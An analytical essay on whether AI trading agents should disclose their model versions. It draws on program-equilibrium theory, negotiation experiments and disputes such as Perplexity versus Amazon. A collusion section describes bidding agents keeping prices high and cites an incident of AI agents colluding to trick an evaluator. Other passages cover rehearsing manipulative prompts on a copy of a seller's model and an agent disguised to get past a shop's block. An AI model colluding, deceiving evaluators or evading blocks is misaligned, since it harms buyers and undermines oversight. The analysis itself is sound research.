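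One fix is for each agent to keep a list of accepted versions and cooperate with any version on it. But the lists can differ. If the patched seller accepts both the old and the new version and the buyer accepts only the old one, the seller cooperates and the buyer defects. The seller then earns 0, compared with 1 under the exact-copy rule. Each agent should therefore also check that its own version is on the other's list.

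The list can't be part of the hashed software, because adding an entry would change the hash that the other side has to list. A trade association could instead sign one list for all coffee traders, so that they all accept the same versions, but it would need time to test each one. If testing takes 5 days and the seller's model changes every 30, the seller is off the list a sixth of the time and both sides get an average payoff of about 2.7. A mistake in testing does more harm than a delay, since an accepted version that defects gets 5 from every partner that trusts it and leaves the partner with 0.

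### Cooperating on proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison of programs' texts with reasoning about their behaviour. Their programs cooperate based on what they can prove about each other, so they don't need the same code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study one such program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches all proofs up to a set length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

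Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if their searches cover long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Take the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If a proof of it existed, DupocBot's search would find the proof and DupocBot would cooperate, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, the proof exists, so both copies find it and cooperate.

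A spelling correction doesn't stop the other side from proving that the patched program cooperates, so both keep earning 3. Nobody can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only when the other program provably will too. CupodBot has the opposite, more dangerous default, cooperating unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by proving that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the payoffs above, CupodBot would get 0 and DupocBot would get 5. A buyer that trusts every version not yet known to be bad takes a similar risk.

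Proof-based cooperation is still far from practical for trading agents. The programs in the paper are a few lines long, yet checking the theory by computer took about 159,000 lines of code. Running the proof searches would be impractical, so the researchers worked out what the programs would do by proving theorems.

Oesterheld's own repair needs no proofs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes it as a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program's move against it and copies that move. The small probability stops two copies of the program from simulating each other forever. At 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average, and a program that always defects earns only 1.2 against it. The drawback for the wholesaler is that its buyer would need a working copy of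 its agent, including the prompt, and could practise on that copy.

### What a version name or hash leaves out

Tennenholtz's theorem assumes that each side reads the whole program that will make the decision, but a model version is only one part of an agent. Suppose both agents cooperate because each has proved that it runs the same weights as the other. The wholesaler's operator then adds an instruction to its agent's prompt to cheat on this order. The hash of the weights stays the same, so the buyer still cooperates, and the wholesaler earns 5 instead of 3. The buyer's operator can do the same, and if both do, each earns 1.

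Duclaux and colleagues prove a general form of this argument. If both players can always change what their program does without changing what the other side observes, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game without disclosure. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, each player then gets a payoff of 1. The theorem covers programs that the players choose without randomising.

Knowing the version can still help a buyer predict the seller's conduct, because versions differ in how often they cooperate and operators don't rewrite their prompts to cheat before every deal. But it can't make a promise credible to a buyer who suspects the seller of planning to cheat. That would require evidence covering the prompt, settings and scaffold as well.

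Even complete evidence would be hard to read. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that another agent can't interpret a neural network's weights, so they have language models write their strategies as source code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models can read such code by asking them whether each of 239 existing strategies would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84.2% with nearly every name in the code scrambled. Models were less accurate on strategies that involve chance.

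The wholesaler could use the same idea by publishing a short program that decides when to confirm an order, and running it in an enclave. The model would still write the messages, but only the program could make commitments. The café chain would then care less about which model wrote the messages.

### Disclosing only to those who have committed

A party may want to prove something about itself and still refuse to open its files. This is surprising in one respect, because the economic argument known as unravelling suggests that being able to prove a fact is often enough to get it disclosed. Suppose that equal numbers of sellers run versions that honour 90%, 70% and 40% of deals, and any seller can prove which version it runs. The 90% sellers will do so. Buyers then expect the remaining sellers to honour 55% of deals on average, which gives the 70% sellers a reason to disclose their version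 too. Buyers can then infer that any seller still silent runs the 40% version.

DiGiovanni and Clifton use an example about war to show how unravelling can fail. Country 1 offers to divide a disputed territory without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 fights. Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose country 1 gains 2 points from a surprise attack on the weak point and loses 3 from an attack on the other place. If it had to guess, it would lose half a point on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would gain 2 points for certain. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two sides fight a war they could have avoided if country 1 had known that country 2 was strong.

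The wholesaler faces the same problem if the only way to prove that its agent never promises goods that are out of stock is to show a prompt that also contains its lowest price. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) even finds that, in some equilibria of its model, a party that can disclose evidence may end up worse off than if it had none.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure depend on the other side's commitment. Each party submits a device that checks the others' devices, then determines what to reveal and how to act. The wholesaler's device would reveal the prompt only to a buyer whose device was bound not to use the price floor. Any other buyer would learn nothing and get worse terms. With such devices, the parties can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least what it would get if the others punished it while keeping their own secrets. In the war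 example, those outcomes include peace, which unconditional disclosure can't guarantee.

Like Tennenholtz's program, the exact devices in the theorem work only with one particular set of partners. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also give a program that, like Oesterheld's, simulates the others. It sometimes cooperates unconditionally, which leaves some room for cheating. If the largest payoff in the game is 5, a cheat can gain at most about 0.1 when the probability of unconditional cooperation is 1%, and about 0.54 when it is 5%.

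Each side still has to show that the code it shared is the code it runs, which is what attestation is for. Sharing the code may also reveal a side's private information before the other side has committed to anything. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's code but report only the agreed results. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may not fit together. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that today's AI systems are not transparent enough for their scheme.

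The box matters especially for version disclosure. A commitment can stop the café chain's agent from using the seller's version in Monday's negotiation, but if the chain's staff learn the version's name, they can still test that model as much as they like afterwards. If the name stays in the box, the staff learn only that the two agents accepted each other.

### How agents respond to what they learn

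The theory assumes that players use information well. Language models are less predictable, and telling an agent whom it faces can make it either more or less cooperative.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a 20-round game. In every round, each model received 10 points and chose how many to put in a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed left the giver 0.2 points worse off and the other player 0.8 points better off. They told some models that they faced "another AI agent" and others that they faced themselves. In the two-player games, no model actually faced itself, because GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3.

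In the first study, the opponent's name changed average contributions by up to about 4 points, in a direction that depended on the instructions. GPT-4o gave 2.25 points less a round when it was told it was facing itself if both players had been instructed to put the common good first, but 2.98 more if both had been instructed to maximise their own points. The effects shrank to 1.3 points or less in a second study, where the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round. In a third, four real copies of one model played together, and Sonnet 4 with the common-good prompt now gave up to almost 2.5 points more when it was told it was playing with copies. Only about 60% of the comparisons in each study were statistically significant, and the models are old.

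This experiment comes closest to version disclosure, though it tested a name without verified evidence. GPT-4o's extra 2.98 points would bring the other player about 2.4 points a round and leave GPT-4o about 0.6 worse off. An operator that knew of such an effect could profit by falsely claiming to run the same model as its counterparty.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) studied the disclosure of agents' preferences instead of their identity. It tested ten models in trading, bargaining and auctions, mostly with copies of the same model playing each other. Some agents received partial information, such as how the other side ranked the goods, while others received exact values and costs. The table shows the agents' gains as a share of the maximum.

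| Setting | Model | Partial information | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Exact values helped some models find better trades and led others to take a larger share. In the trading markets where the second agent had more room to take advantage, GPT-6 Sol made an average of 1.50 counteroffers per negotiation that raised its own gain but reduced the total, up from 0.63 with partial information. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum, and the first agent's fell by 22.5. In the auctions, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so trades that would have benefited both sides fell through. But when there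 was more to work out, with ten kinds of goods to trade instead of two, exact values improved the results of nine of the ten models.

These results give a seller a reason to ask which version the buyer runs before revealing its own costs, since the same facts affected different models so differently. But they are only a rough guide, because most of the games paired copies of one model and the researchers did not repeat each negotiation to measure how much outcomes varied by chance.

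An agent can also understand the other side well and gain nothing from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale with ten terms, from price to colour. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition, giving a ranked summary of the other side's preferences to one side, both or neither. They scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal). When only the seller had the summary, the seller's result fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The buyer's gain is well outside the margin of error, but the seller's loss could be due to chance.

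The model's written reasoning showed that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. Sellers then used this knowledge to accommodate the buyer without asking for enough in return. The final price followed the first price anyone named much more closely than it followed either side's preferences. Requiring each agent to state what it would give and what it wanted in return didn't help. This study also disclosed preferences, so it doesn't show what an agent would do with the name of a model.

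A fourth experiment concerned the place where the agents meet. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked models to describe an invention to a potential investor. The setting was an enclave that deletes everything if the two sides reach no deal, so an inventor's agent that trusts the enclave should speak freely. A second model scored each reply from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (everything revealed) across 2,000 runs with ten models.

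| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It is in an enclave, with no proof | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It is supposedly in an enclave, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed. When it passed, seven revealed more than they had with the bare claim, and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by about 71%. The enclave and the attestations were simulated text, and the evidence included no information about which model the investor's agent ran.

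Still, the lesson applies to version checks. If the wholesaler's operator gives its agent a valid report and relies on the agent to respond sensibly, the result may depend on which model the agent runs. It is safer to have ordinary code compare the buyer's hash with a list and decide which facts the agent may share. The size of the drop after a failure also shows how damaging a false alarm could be, for example when a buyer has updated its agent but not yet its reference values.

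### Rehearsal and refusal

A buyer that knows the seller's version can practise on a copy of it. Suppose one in 100 opening messages makes the seller's model give an unusually large discount. If the café chain tries 500 openings on its own copy overnight, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. If it tried one opening a week on the real agent, it would need almost two years on average. However, the chain has to guess the seller's prompt, so a trick that works on its copy may fail on the real agent.

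The experiments are only somewhat reassuring. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let agents running Kimi-K2 read their rival's previous program before writing their next one. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their rivals most often, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. However, those rivals could also read the agents' programs and adapt, whereas the wholesaler would not know that the café chain was rehearsing. The car buyers and sellers who failed to use their knowledge were also improvising, while a person who tries 500 openings can keep whatever works without needing a strategy.

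The wholesaler can limit the damage by setting its lowest price in the code around the model, where no message can change it. Hiding the version would make rehearsal harder, but an attacker could still practice on several popular models, and honest buyers would lose the benefits of knowing the version.

A declared version also makes it easy to refuse an agent outright, which is reasonable if the version has a bad record. With the earlier figures, the café chain loses an average of 8 per deal with a version that honours 40% of its deals. But refusing all unfamiliar versions can be a mistake. If a new version would honour 70% of its deals, refusing it means the café chain forgoes an average gain of 1 per deal and the wholesaler loses the sale. Strict lists also give sellers on unlisted models a motive to declare a listed one, so the more versions a buyer refuses, the less it can rely on unchecked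 declarations.

### When cooperation is collusion

Whether cooperation is good depends on how it affects people outside the deal. Suppose two wholesalers' agents bid for the café chain's annual contract. Here, cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other bidder. The agents' payoffs are the same as before, but the café chain now benefits when they defect. If the agents are identical and each cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, they could keep prices high in a single round of bidding without exchanging any messages about prices.

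Duclaux and colleagues studied how much two agents need to know about each other for this to happen. They used eight simple programs and slightly different payoffs: 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Each program received a signal about which program it faced, and cooperated if the signal made it likely enough that the other was a program it would cooperate with. The researchers varied the signal's clarity from 0% (no information) to 100% (certain identification). They then simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs became more common.

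Full cooperation appeared suddenly as signals became clearer. When programs required a probability of 80%, no population cooperated fully with signals that were 47% clear, but every population did at 48%. When programs required a probability of 50%, signals about behaviour had to be only 14% clear, and signals about the text of the code only 7%. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

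These thresholds come from toy programs and don't indicate where a threshold might lie for language models. They also depend on assumed answers to some unsolved problems in logic. Under the opposite answers, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but not at a single sharp threshold. Still, the experiment shows that a small increase in what rivals know about each other can have a large effect on whether they compete.

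By the paper's theorem, knowing only the name of each other's model should not be enough for two calculating rivals to collude, because either could secretly change its prompt and undercut the other. Hashes of the prompt and settings would make such secret changes harder, so the evidence that lets a buyer trust a seller would also let two sellers trust each other. Language models may also collude without calculating. The paper cites reports of an incident in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for the others.

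Updates offer some protection, because a patch that ends exact-copy cooperation between a buyer and a seller also ends it between two colluding bidders. The café chain can protect itself more reliably by controlling who sees the declarations. It could require each bidder to declare its version, prompt hash and settings only to the chain, for example in the fuller agent card that A2A allows for callers who have logged in. If the bidders published these details on their public cards, each could regularly check that the other was still running the software that keeps prices high.

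## Why companies withhold the version, and what they can disclose instead

A bidder may not want to make a declaration even if the café chain promises to keep it private. What it wants to hide depends on what it sells. A model provider sells access to its models by name, so it has little reason to hide the name, but it may withhold details such as the routing, the numerical precision or an older model from which it trained the new one. An agent operator sells a finished agent and may want to hide the model's name as well as its own prompt.

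### What companies disclose today

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* recorded public information about 30 agents as of 31 December 2025, before Muse and Dots existed.

| Practice | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default of telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| Developer publishes stable identifying text and network addresses for the agent's web requests | 7 |
| Identifying text resembles that of the Chrome browser | 6 |
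| Agent signs its web requests | 1 |
| Customer can choose among several providers' models | 9 |

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is based on reading documentation and trying demos, not on testing the agents, so some agents may identify themselves even though their developers haven't documented it. When invited to correct their entries, 23% of the companies replied, with substantive comments on only four agents.

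All of these practices are easier than naming a model version. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is the only agent that signs its requests. A shop that checks the signature can confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which model OpenAI is running. Customers who can choose the model know which one they picked, but their suppliers and buyers do not. Business platforms also generally leave it to the customer to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

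A few companies publish system prompts. Anthropic began publishing those of its Claude apps in August 2024, and xAI put Grok's on GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorised edit made the chatbot bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations. These prompts are for the companies' own chat products. An operator that builds an agent on Claude through Anthropic's API writes its own prompt, so the café chain would learn nothing about the wholesaler's agent from the published ones.

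### The base model and the prompt as trade secrets

On 19 March 2026, Anysphere, the company behind the coding agent Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch materials presented the model as Cursor's own and named no outside base model. Within hours, a developer had routed Cursor's traffic through a program on their own computer and read the model's internal name, which ended in `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Kimi K2.5 is a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Cursor confirmed the connection to Kimi the same day and soon blocked this kind of interception. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership.

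The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called not naming the base model "a miss" and promised to name it next time. Cursor plausibly left it out because it worried about how customers would react to a Chinese model, but this is an inference.

The name of a base model is hard to keep secret if one developer can find it in an afternoon. It is also of little use to a competitor, who can download Kimi K2.5 but not the training that Cursor added. A Cursor employee said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining and that the finished model scores differently on benchmarks. Naming the base would have revealed none of Cursor's training data. The leaked name probably revealed more than a declaration would have, since "rl" appears to stand for reinforcement learning and "0317" looks like a date.

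After that much further training, the record of the base model, Kimi K2.5, is a poor guide to Composer 2's behaviour, so disclosing the base model's name would be of limited help to a counterparty. To know when to retest, a counterparty needs only the name "Composer 2" and a promise to change that name when the weights change. The base model matters more to customers who care where their software comes from.

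Prompts are more valuable secrets. Jin and colleagues describe them as proprietary knowledge and consider it unrealistic to make developers run their agents openly for public audits. This is their assumption, but it fits a wholesaler whose prompt contains the lowest price it will accept. It justifies hiding the prompt's text, but not the fact that the prompt has changed, which a hash can show.

### Being refused or charged more

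Disclosing which model a company uses can draw political scrutiny. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. Six months later, two US House committee chairmen opened an inquiry into Airbnb and cited that remark as the main cause for concern, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) also names Anysphere. By November, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor might drop Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

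Chesky's openness gave the lawmakers something to quote. But silence did not protect Anysphere for long. The company did not name its base model at launch, outsiders identified it, and nearly six weeks later Anysphere was drawn into the same inquiry.

Shopping agents face a more direct risk, because a shop that can recognise an agent can also block it. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for the user. Comet runs on the user's own computer and behaves like any other browser, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). A shop could most simply recognise it by its user-agent string, a line of text in each request that identifies the browser. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a string that would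 have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet agent as Google Chrome. By Kaba's account, Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself so that Amazon could monitor security risks and stop conduct that made shopping worse for its customers.

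Perplexity publicly responded by accusing Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It argued that an assistant acting on a person's instructions has the "same permissions" as that person. *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing* infers from this argument that the assistant need not identify itself. Amazon replied that other companies' agents identify themselves when they act for users. It is also an inference that Perplexity stayed quiet to avoid being blocked, though the events Kaba describes would support it.

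Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and the courts have not settled whether a shopping agent must identify itself. In August 2026, an appeals court lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's Comet out of Amazon accounts, on the narrow ground that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses how limited the ruling is. A comment published with the article quotes a footnote that leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. The court left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

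Later that month, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and says that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. If Muse was indeed anonymous, Amazon still identified it less than three weeks after Meta launched it that same month.

These disputes concern whether an agent identifies itself as an agent. If it also named its model version, shops could refuse agents more selectively. Kaba cites published attacks in which outsiders hijacked Comet, and a shop worried about such attacks could refuse only the versions that are still vulnerable. This would help only if the shop were willing to accept the other versions. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, and a different model version would not change that.

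An operator might also withhold the version for fear of getting worse prices. In Anthropic's Project Deal experiment, the stronger model got better prices than the weaker one for the same items. If a buyer's agent disclosed that it was running the weaker model, sellers would learn that they could push harder on price. This motive is an inference from the experiment, and none of the companies in these cases has given it as a reason.

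### Attackers, updates and false statements

Nandakumar and Jennings give security as one reason to hide parts of an agent card, since an attacker who can list everything an agent does may see ways to attack it. Attackers who know the model's name can also practise on that model. Hiding the name only slows them down, because few model families are in wide use. An operator could reasonably disclose its model version to counterparties who have logged in, while withholding the details of any unrepaired flaw.

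Freedom to change the model probably matters most to providers and to operators that route between models. According to the Index, HubSpot's Breeze agents select a model automatically and support only OpenAI models. HubSpot could truthfully declare "an OpenAI model" today, but to be more specific, it would have to record each choice or limit the choices in advance. Disclosing a list of permitted models preserves most of the freedom to switch. The operator can still move work between the listed models to save money, and has to tell buyers only when the list changes.

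Operators also have reason to withhold the version because they could be liable for a false declaration. Suppose the wholesaler's software firm serves 200 buyers who each order weekly, the model changes every 30 days and the firm renews its declaration every 24 hours. About 170 of the 10,400 yearly orders, or 1.7%, would then rest on a declaration that was outdated and therefore false, even though no one intended to deceive.

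The firm can reduce this exposure by claiming less. It could say "our settings named this snapshot at 08:00 today" instead of "our agent runs this version", because the first statement stays true even if the provider redirects the name to another model at noon. The firm could also pass on the provider's signed statement about the weights, so that each company answers only for what it controls. The business platforms that leave disclosure to their customers may be avoiding the same responsibility, though this too is an inference.

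Cost explains why companies don't provide hardware reports better than it explains why they don't name their models. The secure machine that Jin and colleagues used cost about $130 a month more than an ordinary one, whereas adding a model name to an agent card costs almost nothing. Jin and colleagues expect some developers to pay for the hardware in markets where buyers have little trust in agents, because the extra trust can be worth more than the hardware costs.

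### When silence counts as bad news

Buyers can pressure silent sellers to disclose by assuming the worst about them. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) developed the theory behind the unravelling argument in the previous section. The theory assumes that a seller may stay silent but cannot lie, and that buyers know the seller could have disclosed.

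Suppose sellers' agents are worth 10, 20, 30 or 40 to a buyer, all equally likely, and buyers pay whatever they expect an agent to be worth. If nobody discloses, every seller gets the average, 25. A seller whose agent is worth 40 would do better by proving it. Once that seller has disclosed, buyers know that the remaining agents are worth 10, 20 or 30 and pay only 20 for them, so a seller whose agent is worth 30 would also do better by disclosing.

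| Sellers still silent | Price for a silent seller | Gain to the best of them from disclosing free | Gain if disclosing costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | 15 | 9 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 10, 20 | 15 | 5 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −6 |

If disclosure is free, the process continues until only the worst seller is silent, and buyers can infer its quality too. When it costs 6 to disclose, the process stops at the third row. The seller worth 20 would keep 14 after paying to disclose, so it stays silent and receives 15, as does the seller worth 10.

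At that cost, the result also depends on what buyers assume at the start. If they start by valuing every silent seller at 10, the seller worth 20 would rather disclose and keep 14. A trade association could therefore increase disclosure without lowering its cost, by getting its members to ask every seller for the version and treat a refusal as the worst answer.

Most sellers have reason to resist such a custom. When disclosure costs 6 and two of the four types disclose, the seller whose agent is worth 30 keeps 24, slightly less than the 25 it would get if nobody disclosed. The sellers whose agents are worth 10 and 20 lose 10 each. Only the best seller gains, by 9. Buyers still pay what the agents are worth on average, so they benefit only if they use the information to make better decisions, as the café chain does when it declines a bad deal.

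### Why versions often stay hidden anyway

Several of the theory's assumptions fail for model versions. The first is that buyers read silence as bad news. Suppose disclosure is free, but four in five buyers pay a silent seller 25 without thinking about it, while the rest pay 15. A silent seller then gets 23 on average, so a seller worth 20 earns more by saying nothing. Buyers of agents have some reason not to be suspicious, because the standard A2A card has no field for the model. A missing model name therefore tells them little about the seller.

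An operator may also stay silent because it doesn't know which version it runs. The software firm that wrote `chat-latest` into its settings and never read the changelog could not have named its version on 12 October. Buyers can't tell such a firm from one that is hiding a bad version, and may reasonably distrust both.

The theory also requires that buyers can check sellers' claims. If any seller can claim to be worth 40 without risk, all of them will, and buyers will ignore the claim and pay everyone 25. But the check does not have to be perfect. Suppose a seller worth 10 would get 40 if its lie succeeded and nothing if it were caught. With a 75% chance of being caught, it would get 10 on average by lying, the same as by being honest. Some of the outside tests described earlier catch complete substitutions more often than that, but they do much worse when only a few of the replies come from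 a neighbouring release.

Finally, buyers have to agree on which versions are better. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no deception in Andon Labs' test, but without extra safeguards it was easier to hijack than Opus 4.7. Suppose Opus 4.8 is worth 40 to buyers who mainly fear deception and 10 to buyers who mainly fear hijacking, and the two groups are equally large. A seller that names the version publicly gets 25 on average, the same as it gets by staying silent, so it would lose money if disclosure cost anything. The Chinese models raise the same problem, since some customers may see them as a bargain and others as a security risk.

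This last difficulty is smaller when sellers can disclose privately. The seller could show the version only to buyers who fear deception and get 40 from them. But if the other buyers know the seller could have shown them the version too, they may treat its silence as bad news.

### Disclosing less than the version

A seller that won't publish its model version can still give buyers some evidence about it. The table compares four ways to do this, all of which use signed statements.

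| What the seller provides | What the café chain learns before ordering | What it can prove later | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected fields of a signed card | Those fields | The issuer signed those values | That the values are true |
| A hash of a sealed record | Nothing | The seller wrote the record before the dispute | That the record was true |
| A certificate from a third party | The agent's model has a stated property | The certifier vouched for it on that date | The certifier's work, and that the model is still the same |
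| A notice of change | Its records may no longer describe the agent | The seller sent the notice | That no notice means no change |

### Showing some fields of the card

The draft by Nandakumar and Jennings shows how selective disclosure could work for agent cards. A registry issues and signs the card. For each field that the operator may want to hide, the registry combines the field's name and value with a random string, called a salt, and puts only a hash of the combination in the card. To show the café chain one field, the operator's agent sends the field's name, value and salt. The chain hashes them and looks for the result in the signed card. If it finds a match, it knows that the registry signed this value, without learning anything about the hidden fields.

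As with a hash of the prompt, the random string, or salt, stops the café chain from finding the value by hashing every likely answer. Each field needs its own salt, but in the draft's examples at least three fields share one. If a registry reused a salt this way for the model name, a buyer who had received another field with the same salt could use it to check guesses at the model name.

The draft's instructions for checking a field are also inconsistent. The registry hashes an encoded form of the text, but in the verification steps the buyer decodes the text before hashing it. A developer who followed both instructions literally would reject every genuine field.

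The draft always leaves the agent's name, description and `version` visible, where `version` again means the version of the agent's software. Its sample card has no field for the model. If the operator put the model name in an A2A extension, the draft's method would hide or reveal it together with everything else under `capabilities`, so a buyer who only needed to know whether the agent could stream its replies would also receive the model name. Giving the model a separate hidden field would be better.

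A hash in the card doesn't show which field it hides, so a seller that has never declared its model looks the same as one that is concealing it. The café chain therefore has to ask the seller directly. If the seller reveals the field, the chain can forward it with the card to a rival wholesaler. The rival can verify the registry's signature too, which makes the leak more credible than a rumour.

### A sealed record for disputes

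An operator that will not reveal its version before a sale may accept revealing it if a dispute arises. Every Monday, the software firm records the snapshot, settings and prompt behind the seller's agent, adds a random string to the record, and sends the café chain a hash of the record with the first offer. The firm keeps the record. If 40 sacks of coffee fail to arrive and the two sides disagree about whether a new model was to blame, the firm gives the record to an arbitrator, who hashes it and compares the result with the hash the café chain saved.

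A match proves that the firm didn't rewrite its account after the dispute began. The firm could have sealed a false record, but it would have had to do so before knowing which version it would later want to name. The arbitrator could also compare the record with the provider's usage data. Anthropic, for example, lets its customers export this data by model.

The firm should hash each field separately, with a different random string for each, so that it can reveal the model name without revealing its price floor. It can choose to reuse the same strings every week, which lets the café chain see whether the declared model has changed. With new strings each week, the chain learns nothing until the firm opens the record.

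A contract should state what happens if the firm refuses to open the record or claims to have lost it. Otherwise, a firm with a damaging record could keep it sealed. A record with new strings every week can't help the café chain decide whether to order, so it provides none of the earlier benefit of 2.4 per deal from knowing the version. It is useful for settling blame, and perhaps for making the operator more careful.

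### A certificate without the name

A third party that knows the version can answer the buyer's question without naming the model. With the stakes in the earlier example, ordering is worthwhile if the seller's agent honours more than two thirds of its deals. Suppose a certifier tests the version the wholesaler runs and certifies it only if it exceeds that threshold. The old version, which honours 90% of its deals, would pass, and the new version, which honours 40%, would fail. The café chain would make the same decisions as if it knew the version, so an error-free certificate would be worth the full 2.4 per deal. If the certifier wrongly passed the new version one time in ten and wrongly failed the old one just as often, the certificate's value would fall to about 1.7 per deal.

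Companies that sell agents already pay for other kinds of certificates. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 25 have at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, which concerns how a company protects data. Only three have documented third-party testing. The café chain can't learn from a data security certificate whether an agent keeps its delivery promises.

Jin and colleagues object that agents on many platforms have no auditor that everyone trusts. That is a serious problem for an agent like Muse, which deals with thousands of unrelated shops, but a wholesaler and a café chain with a yearly contract only have to agree on one certifier. They should also agree on who pays, because a certifier chosen and paid by the seller has a reason to be lenient.

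A certificate can also reveal more than the seller intended. If the wholesaler could be running any of twelve versions and only three have the certified property, a buyer's chance of guessing the version rises from 1 in 12 to 1 in 3. The certifier can limit this by choosing properties that many versions share. The certifier also needs to know whenever the model changes, since a certificate for the old version doesn't cover its replacement. Access to the operator's usage records would let the certifier check for changes without relying on the operator to report them.

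### A bare notice of change

The smallest useful disclosure is a signed message that the agent's model has changed, without the model's name. The café chain then knows to retest the agent before relying on its past record.

How much the missing name matters depends on what the café chain knows about the possible replacements. Suppose there are three equally likely replacements, which would honour 90%, 70% and 40% of deals. The average is two thirds, so the chain would expect only to break even if it ordered without knowing which one was running. If it knew the name, it would order from the first two and refuse the third, for an average gain of about 2.7 per deal. But it would need to have those figures already, which it would not for a model released last week. In that case, the notice alone may be nearly as useful as the name.

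A notice that the model has changed reveals little to competitors, except through its timing. If the wholesaler announces a change the day after OpenAI releases a model, rivals can probably guess which model it now uses. The wholesaler can make this harder to guess by sending notices only on Monday mornings. That doesn't affect a buyer that orders on Mondays, but an agent that trades all week could act on outdated information for almost a week.

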